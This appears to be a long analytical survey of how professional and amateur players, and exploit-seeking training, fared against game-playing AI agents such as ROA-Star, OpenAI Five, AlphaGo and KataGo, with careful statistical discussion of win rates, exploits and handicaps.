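Some of the problem probably comes from the smaller scale of training. In Huang and colleagues' league, a main exploiter trained for at most $4 \times 10^8$ steps before its reset, about a tenth of what Han and colleagues calculate for AlphaStar. Exploiters trained for ten times as many steps might have found weaknesses that these exploiters missed.

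### Giving the exploiters a goal

Huang and colleagues narrowed the search by giving most exploiters a build recipe taken from a human game. Each recipe lists the first 20 buildings and units, along with some totals for the whole game. They grouped the recipes from about 121,000 replays by similarity and sampled 193 of them. The main agent also practises these recipes, as AlphaStar's did. For each recipe, the system tracks the main agent's win rate and how closely the agent follows the recipe.

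"Exploitative" exploiters start as copies of the current main agent. Each takes one of the 10% of recipes that win most often for the main agent and keeps it until the next reset. Since it starts out playing as well as its target, it can use all its training to perfect one plan, especially the control of individual units.

"Explorative" exploiters start from the human-imitating network. They take recipes from the 15% that the main agent follows least accurately, mostly openings it has hardly learned. One such recipe is the proxy Stargate, in which a player builds an aircraft factory away from their own base, where the opponent may not look for it.

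Exploiters needed a different reward to learn these rare recipes. AlphaStar's reward measured how many changes would turn the agent's build order into the recipe, so an exploiter could score well by building the common items and leaving out the unusual building that made the plan work. The new reward counts correct items only up to the first mistake, and an extra training term pushes the exploiter towards the item it got wrong. Huang and colleagues tested six rare recipes. Exploiters never got the last item right with the old reward, but with the new one they got it right 50% to 80% of the time when every earlier item was correct.

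At each reset, an exploiter has a 50% chance of becoming explorative and a 30% chance of becoming exploitative. Otherwise it trains without a recipe, as in AlphaStar. All the recipes come from games by players above 4,100 MMR, so the search covers rare human openings much better than plans no person has tried.

### Prediction and scouting

Huang and colleagues also wanted the agent to react to its opponent. They watched AlphaStar's published ladder replays and found that it rarely scouted effectively and that Grandmaster players had easily beaten it with cannon rushes. The replays are better evidence of that weakness than DeepMind's own reports, but they can't include many such losses. AlphaStar's final Protoss agent lost only three ladder games to Protoss players, though half-trained versions also played on the ladder.

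ROA-Star has a separate network that estimates what the opponent is hiding. It takes in the enemy units and buildings seen so far and predicts how many of each type exist, which technologies the opponent is researching, and whether important buildings stand outside the opponent's base. The main agent receives the network's internal summary of the opponent's strategy as an extra input.

The same network provides a reward for scouting. Its error at time $t$ is the cross-entropy

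$$H(t) = -\sum_i y_i \log P_i$$

where the sum runs over the possible answers to each question, $y_i$ is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, and $P_i$ is the probability that the network gave it. Every 30 seconds the agent receives

$$r = \max(H(t) - H(t_{\min}),\, 0)$$

where $t_{\min}$ is the moment in the next 30 seconds when the error is lowest. Suppose the opponent has secretly built a Dark Shrine, which allows invisible soldiers, and the network gives this a probability of 20%. That answer adds −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, to the error. If a scout then sees the building and the estimate rises to 95%, the contribution drops to 0.05 and the agent earns about 1.56. A rising error costs it nothing, because the later stages of a game are harder to predict anyway.

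Huang and colleagues trained two agents for five days, one with the prediction and scouting changes and one without, and tested them against four programs that each followed a fixed strategy. Against the program that used Stalkers able to teleport short distances, the changes raised the win rate from 22% to 52%. Against the other three, they raised it by 6 to 10 percentage points. But the prediction network was trained only on human games and stayed fixed during league training, so its estimates are probably least reliable against opponents that play least like humans.

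### The ten-day comparison

Huang and colleagues trained ROA-Star and the AlphaStar copy for ten days each with the same computing power. They then had each of the two main agents play 100 games against every program from both leagues.

| | AlphaStar copy | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Worst-case win rate | 1% | 44% |
| Score of the whole league against the other league | 22% | 78% |

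For the last row, each league used its best mixture of programs against the other's. The averages differ by 14 points and the worst cases by 43. One of the programs in this test beat the AlphaStar copy 99 times in 100, a weakness that would not be visible from a respectable average win rate such as 70%.

Both parts of the new method seem to matter. In a five-day test against other main agents only, the AlphaStar copy had a worst-case win rate of 6%. Adding prediction and scouting raised it to 19%, adding goal-conditioned exploiters raised it to 21%, and adding both raised it to 50%. With randomly chosen recipes for the exploiters, it was 12%.

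The 1% is for a copy of AlphaStar that trained for ten days and completed only about 5% of the original's training steps, so it doesn't describe the agent that DeepMind put on the ladder. The opponents also came from two leagues, and each agent had trained in one of them. ROA-Star had already played earlier versions of many of the most varied exploiters, while the AlphaStar copy faced them for the first time.

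### The games against people

The human test used the 50-day version of ROA-Star on its training map, again with Protoss against Protoss. The researchers limited the agent to one decision about every 130 milliseconds. It averaged fewer than 240 actions a minute, with peaks below 800.

Jieshi, Cyan and MacSed each played two sessions of ten games, a week apart. They had breaks of three minutes between games and 20 minutes after every fifth game, which they could use to plan and watch replays of their games. The games averaged about ten minutes, and the shortest lasted three. At the end, Huang and colleagues invited herO, who had recently won a major tournament, to play two best-of-three matches. The rankings below come from Aligulac, a website that rates StarCraft II professionals.

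| Opponent | Rank among Protoss professionals | Agent's wins | Human wins | Human win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| herO | 2 | 3 | 2 | 40% | 22 points |
| Jieshi | 19 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 11 points |
| Cyan | 25 | 12 | 8 | 40% | 11 points |
| MacSed | 39 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 11 points |
| Amateurs | – | 20 | 0 | 0% | – |

The professionals did clearly better than the amateurs. A player with a true win rate of 14% would lose 20 games in a row only about one time in twenty, and the three professionals who completed full series won 47% of their games.

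The gap between the amateurs' and professionals' results is hard to relate to rank because Huang and colleagues give neither the amateurs' ratings nor the number of games each person played. They also use "amateur" for the 14 Protoss players AlphaStar met on the ladder, in games close to the top of the human range. If ROA-Star's amateur opponents were that good, a fairly small difference in human skill separated losing every game from winning nearly half. If they were ordinary players, the gap is unsurprising. Practice may also explain some of the gap, since the professionals did worse in their early games than in their later ones.

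The professionals' win rates show no visible trend with rank. MacSed, ranked 39th, did as well as Jieshi and better than Cyan. But over 20 games, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 20}$, or about 11 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two players is about 16. If one professional were 50 Elo points stronger than another, and that gap carried over fully to games against the agent, their win rates might be 57% and 50%. Detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 400 games per player.

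The three players were also close to one another in strength. Spawning Tool, a replay archive, has a tournament game from 12 November 2023 in which Cyan beat Jieshi, and another Cyan win over him from that morning. So although rank made no large difference between 19th and 39th place, these series can't show whether it stops mattering at the top.

### The falling win rate

ROA-Star led all three professionals at the start, but its win rate fell as they learned about it and tried more strategies. Huang and colleagues write that it "won BO3 and BO5 matches against all the players", apparently counting the first three and first five games of each series as best-of-three and best-of-five matches. If so, it won at least three of its first five games against each professional. The professionals won 28 of the 60 games overall, so they would have won at most 6 of the 15 early games and at least 22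 of the 45 later ones. Jieshi and MacSed would each have won at least 8 of their last 15.

All three professionals would therefore have lost a best-of-five, although two of them tied over 20 games. MaNa and TLO did not have this chance to catch up because they faced a different AlphaStar agent in every game.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the players found no strategy that could keep beating the agent, because its final win rates were all at least 50%. Those rates don't rule out such a strategy, since they cover the whole series, including the games before a player had learned anything. A player who won two of the first ten games while experimenting and eight of the next ten with a plan that worked would have found one and still finished at 10–10.

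The falling curve isn't proof of an exploit either. A win rate over all games so far swings widely at first. If the agent wins its first two games, the curve starts at 100% and can only go down. The players may also have got used to the agent's habits, as they would with a new human opponent, though a human would have been adapting too.

The totals make it unlikely that any player quickly found a reliable exploit. A player who, after five games, found a plan that won 90% of the time and kept using it would have won 13 or 14 of the last 15 games, but nobody finished with more than ten wins. ROA-Star's varied strategy may have helped prevent this, since a plan that beats one opening can fail against the next.

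The players had mixed incentives to repeat a winning plan. The researchers had encouraged them to try many methods, which meant giving up a winning plan to test another. But players could also choose between a flat fee of 100 yuan a game and a fee of 150 yuan for a win and 50 for a loss, which pays more to anyone who wins over half their games. Jieshi and MacSed chose the second option, won exactly half their games and each earned 2,000 yuan, the same as Cyan, who had taken the flat fee. Cyan had the least financial reason to repeat a winning plan and won two fewer games than either of the others, but that difference is well within chance.

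Little has been published about what the professionals tried. Huang and colleagues name only the cannon rush, which at least one professional played. The agent scouted it and defended in time, which is good evidence that the new training fixed a known weakness. It is unclear whether a new weakness appeared in the second session. Another ten games in which Jieshi or MacSed repeated whatever had worked best would have been a much stronger test.

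herO's games went a similar way. He lost his first match 0–2 and won his second 2–1, with 100 dollars at stake each time. Five games are too few to tell whether the world's second-ranked Protoss player had learned something or just played better.

### TStarBot-X and StarCraft Commander

Two earlier agents, TStarBot-X and StarCraft Commander (SCC), played shorter series against people whose skill levels were further apart. TStarBot-X is the Zerg agent from Han and colleagues. Wang, Song and colleagues (2020, *SCC*) built SCC, a Terran agent, at the Beijing company inspir.ai.

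| Agent | Opponent | Agent's training | Agent's wins–losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TStarBot-X | Master, not a Zerg specialist | 47 days | 11–0 |
| TStarBot-X | Master, not a Zerg specialist | 49 days | 13–0 |
| TStarBot-X | Grandmaster, Zerg | 55 and 57 days | 7–0 |
| TStarBot-X | Grandmaster, top 50 in a region | 55 days | 4–1 |
| SCC | Diamond, 3,800 MMR | 23 days | 5–0 |
| SCC | Master, 5,000 MMR | 30 days | 4–1 |
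| SCC | Grandmaster, 5,500 MMR | 39 days | 3–2 |
| SCC | Grandmaster, 5,200 MMR | 47 days | 5–0 |

On the ladder, Master ranks below Grandmaster, and Diamond ranks below Master. The only person to beat TStarBot-X was a Grandmaster, which fits the idea that rank matters, but that was one win in 36 games. Both Master players had to play Zerg, which was not their race, so their results probably understate their ability. The Grandmaster who won a game said the agent was poor at multitasking and at handling attacks in several places. People made similar complaints about AlphaStar.

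In SCC's first three series, human wins rose from zero to one to two as the players' ratings rose, but a player rated 5,200 then lost all five games. Each tester played a newer version of SCC than the previous tester did, so the table doesn't separate the players' skill from the agent's progress. Wang and colleagues estimate that the version that won the last series was 170 Elo points above the one the 5,500-rated player faced, enough to win about 73% of games between the two versions.

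Wang and colleagues asked the testers to play cheese in some of these games. They report that SCC dealt with it well, but give no separate score. They had already trained SCC's exploiters to use some human rushes. For example, ordinary exploiters had trouble learning the reaper rush, an early Terran attack, so the researchers rewarded some of them for following that plan. This was an earlier form of the goal-conditioned training in ROA-Star.

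In June 2020, SCC also beat two professional champions, TIME and TooDming, 2–0 each. It picked one of three main agents for each test game and used all three in the live matches, so human players had little chance to study any one of them. By the end of training, it averaged around 400 actions a minute, with peaks of up to 1,000, and Huang and colleagues object that it had no proper speed limit. As with AlphaStar's exhibition matches, its speed may have compensated for weaker decisions.

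### Later agents and outside adversaries

The Chinese company SenseTime (2022) claimed that its agent DI-star had reached parity with top professionals after five weeks of training and 100 million games. The announcement gives no scores, so it provides little evidence about how ladder rank relates to success against agents.

ROA-Star's exploiters searched for weaknesses while it was still learning. A stronger check would be to train a new adversary against the finished agent. *Imitating Opponent to Win* describes one general method, from 2022, in which the adversary learns to imitate its target so that it can anticipate the target's moves. Nobody is known to have run such an attack on the final ROA-Star or AlphaStar. Outsiders could try it on TStarBot-X or DI-star, which their developers released publicly.

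Research on the game continues. *Adaptive Command* (2025), for example, uses language models to adjust a StarCraft II agent's policy during play. But there seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 of a learned StarCraft II agent against ranked human players. ROA-Star's 60 games against Jieshi, Cyan and MacSed are apparently still the longest published series of this kind.

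## OpenAI Five and other agents opened to the public

Three professionals playing 20 games each can try only a limited number of ideas. In an open challenge, anyone can play the agent as often as they like, knowing that it is a program. AlphaStar's anonymous ladder test had the opposite design. The best-documented open challenges involve agents that the AI company OpenAI built for the game Dota 2.

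In Dota 2, two teams of five players start from bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own spells, and earns gold to buy items that make the hero stronger. Groups of weak computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, march from each base towards the other along three lanes guarded by towers. A team wins by destroying the Ancient, the main building in the enemy base. A game usually takes about 45 minutes.

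### The one-against-one bot

OpenAI's first Dota 2 agent played a smaller, one-on-one version of the game. It learned by self-play, and OpenAI showed it in August 2017 at The International, the game's world championship. According to Dot Esports, the exhibition games were played in the middle lane, and both sides used the same hero, Shadow Fiend. A player won by killing the opponent twice or destroying a tower.

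OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) gives the results against strong players and those players' ladder ratings. For comparison, 58% of Dota 2 players were rated below 3,000 and 99.99% below 7,500.

| Date | Player | Rating | Bot's wins–losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Blitz | 6,200 | 3–0 |
| 7 August | Pajkatt | 8,500 | 2–1 |
| 7 August | CC&C | 8,900 | 3–0 |
| 9 August | Arteezy | 10,000 | 10–0 |
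| 10 August | Sumail | 8,300 | 6–0 |
| 10 August | Sumail, against the 9 August version | 8,300 | 1–2 |
| 11 August | Dendi | 7,300 | 2–0 |

The highest-rated player lost all ten of his games. Sumail, rated 1,700 points lower but known as a top one-against-one player, then won two of three games against what was apparently the same version. If the two players had been equally likely to win each game, the chance that both wins would be Sumail's was only about 4%. He had also just played six games against the newer version, so his one-against-one skill or that practice may have mattered more than his rating.

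Pajkatt won his game by buying a magic wand, a healing item, unusually early. He lured the bot into a fight that it should have won and then healed himself. The bot was very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never played against an early wand, because in training it chose from a list of a few dozen item sets. OpenAI added Pajkatt's set to the list. By Thursday the bot was casting spells out of its opponent's sight, which stops the wand from charging, a rule that OpenAI's own team had not known about.

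OpenAI also let visitors play the bot, and Upcomer's *OpenAI Five defeat Dota 2 champions OG in showmatch* reports that winners were promised a free in-game item. The visitors played more than 1,000 games and tried to win by any means possible. OpenAI sorted the successful exploits into three types:

- **Leading the creeps astray.** The player walked behind the bot's towers and attracted its creeps as they appeared, over and over, until dozens were chasing the player around the map. Eventually the bot's tower fell.
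- **Buying speed.** Two cheap items, Orb of Venom and Wind Lace, let the player outrun the bot at the start and get an early kill. The player then needed only one more.
- **Winning the first fight.** Several players rated 6,000 to 7,000 killed the bot almost immediately by landing three to five of Shadow Fiend's blasts in quick succession.

The creep trick worked because creeps do most of the routine damage in a lane. While the bot's creeps were away chasing the player, the player's own creeps could wear down the tower. A competent person would notice and respond, but the bot had learned only from games against copies of itself. Those copies presumably had no reason to wander behind enemy towers, so the bot had no practice in responding. It had, by contrast, learned an obscure rule about wands because that rule mattered in those games.

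The last of the three exploits took a lot of skill, according to OpenAI, and the players who managed it were far above average. OpenAI doesn't give the ratings of the people who used the other two, or say how many of the 1,000 games visitors won. At least one other trick, distracting the bot with a courier (the unit that carries items to a hero), failed.

### OpenAI Five and the professional teams

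OpenAI Five played the full five-against-five game, with a copy of the same neural network controlling each hero. Berner, Brockman and colleagues report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that it played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against older versions. It had no exploiters like AlphaStar's. To prepare it for unfamiliar opponents, the researchers randomised parts of the training games, such as the heroes and the items they bought.

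Even in the final matches, the agent could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, and both sides played without a few items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules decided which items the agent bought and kept ready, which spells it improved and what its courier did. The agent reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, and it received all visible information at once, while people have to click around the map to see it.

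| Date | Opponent | Agent's wins–losses | Game lengths in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Team of commentators and former professionals | 2–1 | 22, 25, 36 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | 17, 49, 39 |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | 0–1 | 52 |
| 23 August 2018 | Chinese all-star team | 0–1 | 46 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | 49, 48, 32 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 | 24, 25, 28, 26 |
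| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | 17, 32, 28 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 | 38, 21 |

The first two rows come closest to a comparison of ranks. The two teams played within four days of each other, on the same version of Dota 2. According to OpenAI (2018), the players in the first team were in the top 0.05%, and four of the five had played professionally. They lost both games in which the agent chose its own heroes. They won only the third, for which the live audience had deliberately given the agent a bad line-up, and the agent estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before that game started. Team Secret, an active professional team, lost its first game in 17 minutes and won the next two without such help. This fits the idea that rank matters, though there were very few games and Team Secret may also have learned from its first loss.

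The professionals' wins in August 2018 look mostly like ordinary good play. All the agent's wins that month took 25 minutes or less, and all its losses took at least 35. Berner and colleagues explain that the early agent preferred large group fights to gathering resources, so it either won quickly or fell too far behind to recover. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) says the agent had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both championship games, and credits paiN Gaming's win to high-level strategic pushes. There were also signs of exploits. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* reports that both teams spent some time trapping the agent's heroes in situations it hadn't learned to escape.

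By April 2019, OpenAI had put about eight times as much computation into training, and the agent beat OG, the reigning world champions. Irpan (2019), in *openai finals*, notes that OG were only 11th in one Elo ranking of teams by then. OG picked a line-up to exploit the agent's supposed trouble with early ambushes and randomness, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*.

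The small pool of heroes helped the agent choose its line-up. With 17 heroes there are about 4.9 million possible pairs of line-ups, few enough for OpenAI to estimate the agent's chance of winning with each pair and have a program choose the best hero on each turn. After OG's first choice, the agent's estimated chance of winning rose from 53% to 65%.

Afterwards an interviewer asked OG's captain, N0tail, how his team would do with more games. He was sure they would win at least one out of five, and he thought that with 50 they would start winning "very very reliably". OG never got to play those 50 games, but OpenAI Five was certainly beatable. Berner and colleagues later trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final settings, and it won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. Rerun learned by self-play and wasn't trained specifically to beat OpenAI Five.

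### The Arena

Five days after the match with OG, OpenAI opened the agent to the public in the OpenAI Arena for the weekend of 18–21 April. OpenAI (2019) said it wanted to find out how far people could exploit or reliably beat the agent. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI had switched off learning, so everyone faced the same agent, and that teams repeated whatever had worked.

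Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against OpenAI Five. The agent won 7,215 games, or 99.4%, and 29 teams won the other 42. OpenAI counted a game as a win for the agent if the human players abandoned it, and 3,140 wins came that way, including some where players left right after the heroes were chosen. Excluding abandoned games, the agent won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%.

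The first human win came after 459 games, when Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, won in 45 minutes, according to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports 115 winning players with an average rating of 6,500, 63% of them in Immortal, the top rank. OpenAI put a rating of 5,000 at about the 95th percentile that month, and the 15,019 people who entered the competitive games can't plausibly have averaged close to 6,500.

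One team won ten games. The other 28 winning teams shared 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won exactly once. Reports differ on how the remaining wins were distributed. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) says three other teams won three games in a row, but that would leave only 23 wins for the other 25 winning teams. GamesBeat's figures are also slightly inconsistent.

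ONE Esports describes how the ten-win team played. The team avoided group fights and attacked buildings in whichever lane the agent had left, a common strategy called split-pushing. It killed the agent's creeps before they reached the team's base, because buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are near. Its heroes used invisibility to escape ambushes, or to attack a building and run away. When the agent's Ancient was exposed, the agent was slow to defend it, and the team destroyed it quickly with items bought for damaging buildings.

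Split-pushing can win games between human teams, but against OpenAI Five it was close to an exploit. The agent still relied heavily on group fights and had trained against copies of itself that did the same, so an opponent who refused to fight took away much of what it was best at. The hand-written rules may have made this weakness worse. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, called the scripted parts a clear weakness that training would not change, though he thought the agent could have learned to deal with invisibility. OpenAI team member nadipity explained in a Reddit question session that a script also bought the agent's healing items and its wards, which reveal parts of the map.

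Players shared what they found on Reddit and Discord, so many teams could have heard about these weaknesses while the Arena was still open. Human teams still won only 42 games. The plan seems to have been hard to carry out, since a team had to survive for half an hour or more against an agent that had just beaten the world champions. Brockman concluded that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-written bots. ONE Esports doesn't name the ten-win team or give its players' ratings, so it is unclear how much skill the plan took.

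### Luck and the number of attempts

With thousands of attempts, some teams will win by chance. If humans had the same 0.58% chance of winning every Arena game, they would still have won about 42 games, and nearly all the winning teams would have won only once. A single win is therefore weak evidence of a team's skill.

Repeated wins are much better evidence. The 3,193 teams played 7,257 games, which makes 4,064 pairs of consecutive games by the same team. If every team had a 0.58% chance of winning each game, the expected number of pairs with two wins would be 4,064 × 0.0058², or about 0.14. GamesBeat reports that four teams won at least two in a row. Some teams clearly had a much better chance than others, and luck can't explain ten wins by one team.

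The winners also played more games than the average team. GamesBeat reports their win rate as 24%. If that figure pools all their games, the 29 teams played about 175, or six each, compared with just over two for the average team. Strong players may have been more willing to keep trying. Volunteers are not a random sample of the ladder, and without the ratings of the teams that lost, nobody can calculate how the chance of winning rose with rank.

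Open challenges are good at finding rare exploits. If a fraction $f$ of teams would find a particular exploit, the chance that at least one of $n$ teams finds it is

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If one team in a thousand would find a given exploit, the chance that at least one of the Arena's 3,193 teams finds it is about 96%. With 90 opponents, the number of games AlphaStar's final agents played on the ladder, the chance is about 9%, even if every opponent is looking for an exploit. The Arena lasted only four days, though, so it is a weak test of exploits that take weeks of practice.

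### ChoomBattler and Generals.io

Luck matters even more in card games. ChoomBattler is a fan-made website for playing the official Cyberpunk collectible card game. Playground.ru, a Russian gaming site, reports that ChoomBattler's developers became suspicious of an account that had reached first place with 92 wins and 5 losses, playing almost all its games within a day without a break for sleep. The account's owner said the player was a neural network, built as a personal experiment, that had learned by playing millions of games against itself.

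Instead of banning the agent, the developers took it off the leaderboard, named it "The Rogue AI" and let anyone play it in unrated matches. It sees only what a human opponent would see. Playground.ru gives its record as more than 15,500 wins and 468 losses, a win rate of about 97%. Anyone who beats it gets a badge.

The badge is weak evidence of skill. A player with a 3% chance of winning each game has an even chance of at least one win after about 24 games, and a player with lucky cards can beat a program that makes no mistakes. Playground.ru doesn't give the winners' ranks or the number of games each person played. A reliable exploit could also go unnoticed in the total. If one player had used it to win 90 of 100 games, the agent's win rate against everyone else would be 97.6% instead of 97.1%.

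The bot lost 5% of its games on the ladder and 3% in the open matches. With only 97 ladder games, that difference could be due to chance, so there is no sign that people did better once they knew they were playing a program. But the two groups of opponents probably differed, since a ladder pairs its leader with strong players and anyone could play in the open matches.

The two best human players of Generals.io, a simple online war game, did much better against a learned agent. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* reports that the agent reached first place on the one-on-one ladder and scored 199–70 against them. They won 26% of the games, about what the Elo formula predicts for players rated 180 points below their opponent. That looks more like an ordinary gap in strength than an exploit, although the combined score doesn't show whether the two players improved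 as they played.

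## Professional Go players against AlphaGo and KataGo

Hand speed complicates the StarCraft II and Dota 2 results, but it doesn't matter in Go. The players take turns, both see the whole board, and they have hours to think in a formal match. Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, played DeepMind's AlphaGo on even terms in 2016. Shin Jin-seo, the current world number one, played KataGo with a head start in July 2026.

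### The rules of Go

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty crossing of a 19-by-19 grid, and stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty crossings next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A group that surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. A group without two eyes usually dies, unless it can capture one of the groups around it first. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

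Black moves first, which is worth about seven points, so in an even game White receives around 7.5 points of compensation, called komi. In a two-stone handicap game, Black puts down two stones before White's first move, and White's komi drops to half a point. Interviewed in Lantz's *go lives*, the American Go teacher Nate Morse values this head start at 18 or 18.5 points.

### How Go programs choose moves

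AlphaGo and KataGo both combine a neural network with a search. KataGo's creator, David Wu, explains the method in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. The network takes in a board position, estimates each player's chance of winning, and lists plausible next moves with a probability for each. The program then tries out promising moves on an internal board, uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions, and tries out replies, repeating this perhaps thousands of times. The search often corrects the network's initial output.

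There are far too many continuations to try them all. In a common version of the search, the program follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(a)}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average winning chance found so far after that move, $P(a)$ is the network's probability for it, $N$ is the number of times the search has visited the position, $n(a)$ is the number of times it has tried the move there, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that look plausible and have had few tries. With $c$ at 1 and 1,600 visits, a move that the network rated at 40% and the search has tried 99 times has a bonus of 0.4 × 40/100, or 0.16. A move rated at 0.01% that the search has never tried has a bonus of just 0.004. If that move happens to be brilliant, the search may never look at it.

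In training, the program plays itself using the search, and the network learns to predict the stronger moves that the search finds. A better network improves the search, which gives the network better games to learn from. AlphaGo had a head start because its network first learned to predict about 30 million moves from games between strong amateurs.

### Lee Sedol's fourth game

Lee lost the first three games of the match, in Seoul in March 2016. He played White in the fourth, as he had in game two, and repeated that game's first 11 moves. He then took territory along the edges and in the corners and let AlphaGo build a large area of influence at the top and in the centre, so the game depended on whether he could break into that area. AlphaGo was very good at accumulating small gains, and Lee apparently wanted a game that small gains would not decide. By move 76, commentators thought he was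 losing.

Move 78 was a wedge, a white stone placed between black stones in the centre. It made the fighting there much more complicated, and Gu Li, another top professional, said he had not foreseen it. AlphaGo answered badly with move 79, when it estimated its chance of winning at 70%. That estimate did not collapse until move 87. Lee was ahead by move 92, and AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

AlphaGo had therefore misjudged the position for about eight moves. David Ormerod, who analysed the match for the website Go Game Guru, suspected that the cause was a known weakness of this kind of search, which can discard a line that looks unlikely but turns out to matter. Once its estimated chance of winning had collapsed, AlphaGo played a run of very bad moves. It chose moves by their chance of winning and ignored the margin, so it had little basis for choosing when every move looked like losing.

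Finding move 78 took exceptional skill, and Lee had adapted his strategy after three defeats, but he had no method for beating AlphaGo. In game five he asked for Black, began with a similar plan of taking corner territory, and led after an early mistake by AlphaGo, but lost. One win in five games is compatible with a true winning chance of about 1% to 70%, so the score alone is only a rough measure of the gap between them. The following year AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0.

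### Shin Jin-seo and the two-stone handicap

By 2026 nobody proposed another even match. Shin Jin-seo, who is 26 and has won eight major world titles, chose a two-stone handicap against KataGo. According to Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, Shin did so because people can't beat AI in an even game and he thought three stones would favour him.

Shin had five hours for each game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move on a machine with four graphics cards. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that KataGo had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking.

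| Game | Date | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | 245 |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

Shin's win, with a two-stone handicap, is the first official series win over KataGo, but some of the coverage made it sound like a bigger upset. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* leaves the handicap out of its headline, though the article explains it. The Korea Herald opened its report of the second game by calling Shin the first professional to beat KataGo and added "in an official match" only later. That qualification matters because professionals practise against KataGo all the time in games that nobody officially records, and an amateur had already beaten it without a handicap.

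KataGo rated Black's chance of winning at 99% before the first move of each game. The network learned to make this estimate from self-play, so it applies to games in which both sides play like KataGo. It is a poor predictor of whether a human with two extra stones will win, as Shin's loss in the first game showed.

The points are more informative. Shin started about 18.5 points ahead, so he gave up roughly 14 points over the second game and 7 over the third. Morse said that losing only 7 points would make an even game without komi close, but he didn't believe Shin could do it. With normal komi, the same play would lose by about 7 points. Shin would also have no lead to give up in an even game to keep the position simple.

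### How Shin prepared and played

The Korea Times reports that Shin studied KataGo for months, while Shin said he prepared for a month. He planned to avoid fights and keep as much of his lead as possible until the endgame. He put his chances below 10% if the game turned into a fight and at 60–70% or more if it was decided late (Ryu, 2026, *인공지능 잡으러 신공지능이 간다…신진서 “2승 이상 거두고 싶다”*).

KataGo's second move of the first game approached a corner stone from an unusual distance. Shin thought the move might have lost KataGo a point, but it made his preparation useless. Morse recalls Shin saying in an interview that he took the move as a sign that KataGo was playing to exploit him, so he defended too much and then felt he had to attack. Shin tried to split White's stones in the middle of the game, lost five stones in a corner and eventually resigned.

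In the second game, he steered the lower-right corner into a joseki, an established sequence that both sides know to be sound. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that the sequence ran 53 moves, took about five minutes and settled a quarter of the board. A settled corner leaves less room for the complications in which a person loses points.

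The sequence is so intricate that even professionals still make mistakes in it against each other. Shin had learned the correct moves from KataGo's own analysis, but KataGo's search has no way to represent an opponent who has memorised them. It evaluates the sequence as a hard fight that the players have to work out during the game.

Shin did not avoid fighting altogether. Later in the second game he cut a large white group in two, and at one point his estimated chance of winning fell to 89%. Korea JoongAng Daily presents the cut as the decisive choice of the game. But Shin told Seoul Shinmun's *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다* (2026) that he had been seven or eight points ahead without knowing it, and would have played more safely if he had known. Morse thinks programs are furthest ahead of people in this kind of judgment. He thinks Shin calculated sequences at least as well as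 KataGo in this match, but KataGo was much better at judging which of two finished sequences was worth more.

The third game followed the plan closely. There was no large fight before the middle of the game, and Shin built a framework of stones from the top of the board into the centre. Segye Ilbo's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* quotes the commentator Park Jung-sang, who was impressed that Shin knowingly accepted a small loss in the upper right to keep the position simple. Shin counted the score repeatedly, and his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%.

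### Exploit or good play?

Shin's preparation resembled an exploit in some ways, because he studied one opponent and planned around its habits. He told Seoul Shinmun that he wanted to take advantage of KataGo playing only the "blue spot", the move that analysis software highlights as best. After the match, he said that KataGo's weakness might be that it is "too perfect", since it takes no desperate risks even when behind.

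A strong human who gives a handicap usually takes risks. The stronger player, White, is losing from the start and may not be able to win with sound moves alone, so White plays awkward or slightly unsound moves that a weaker opponent is likely to answer wrongly. KataGo normally chooses moves that work against an opponent as strong as itself. It also estimates the final margin, so even when its chance of winning is close to zero, it can still rank a 10-point loss above a 15-point loss. That probably explains why it chased Shin steadily without gambling, and why its play did not deteriorate as AlphaGo's had.

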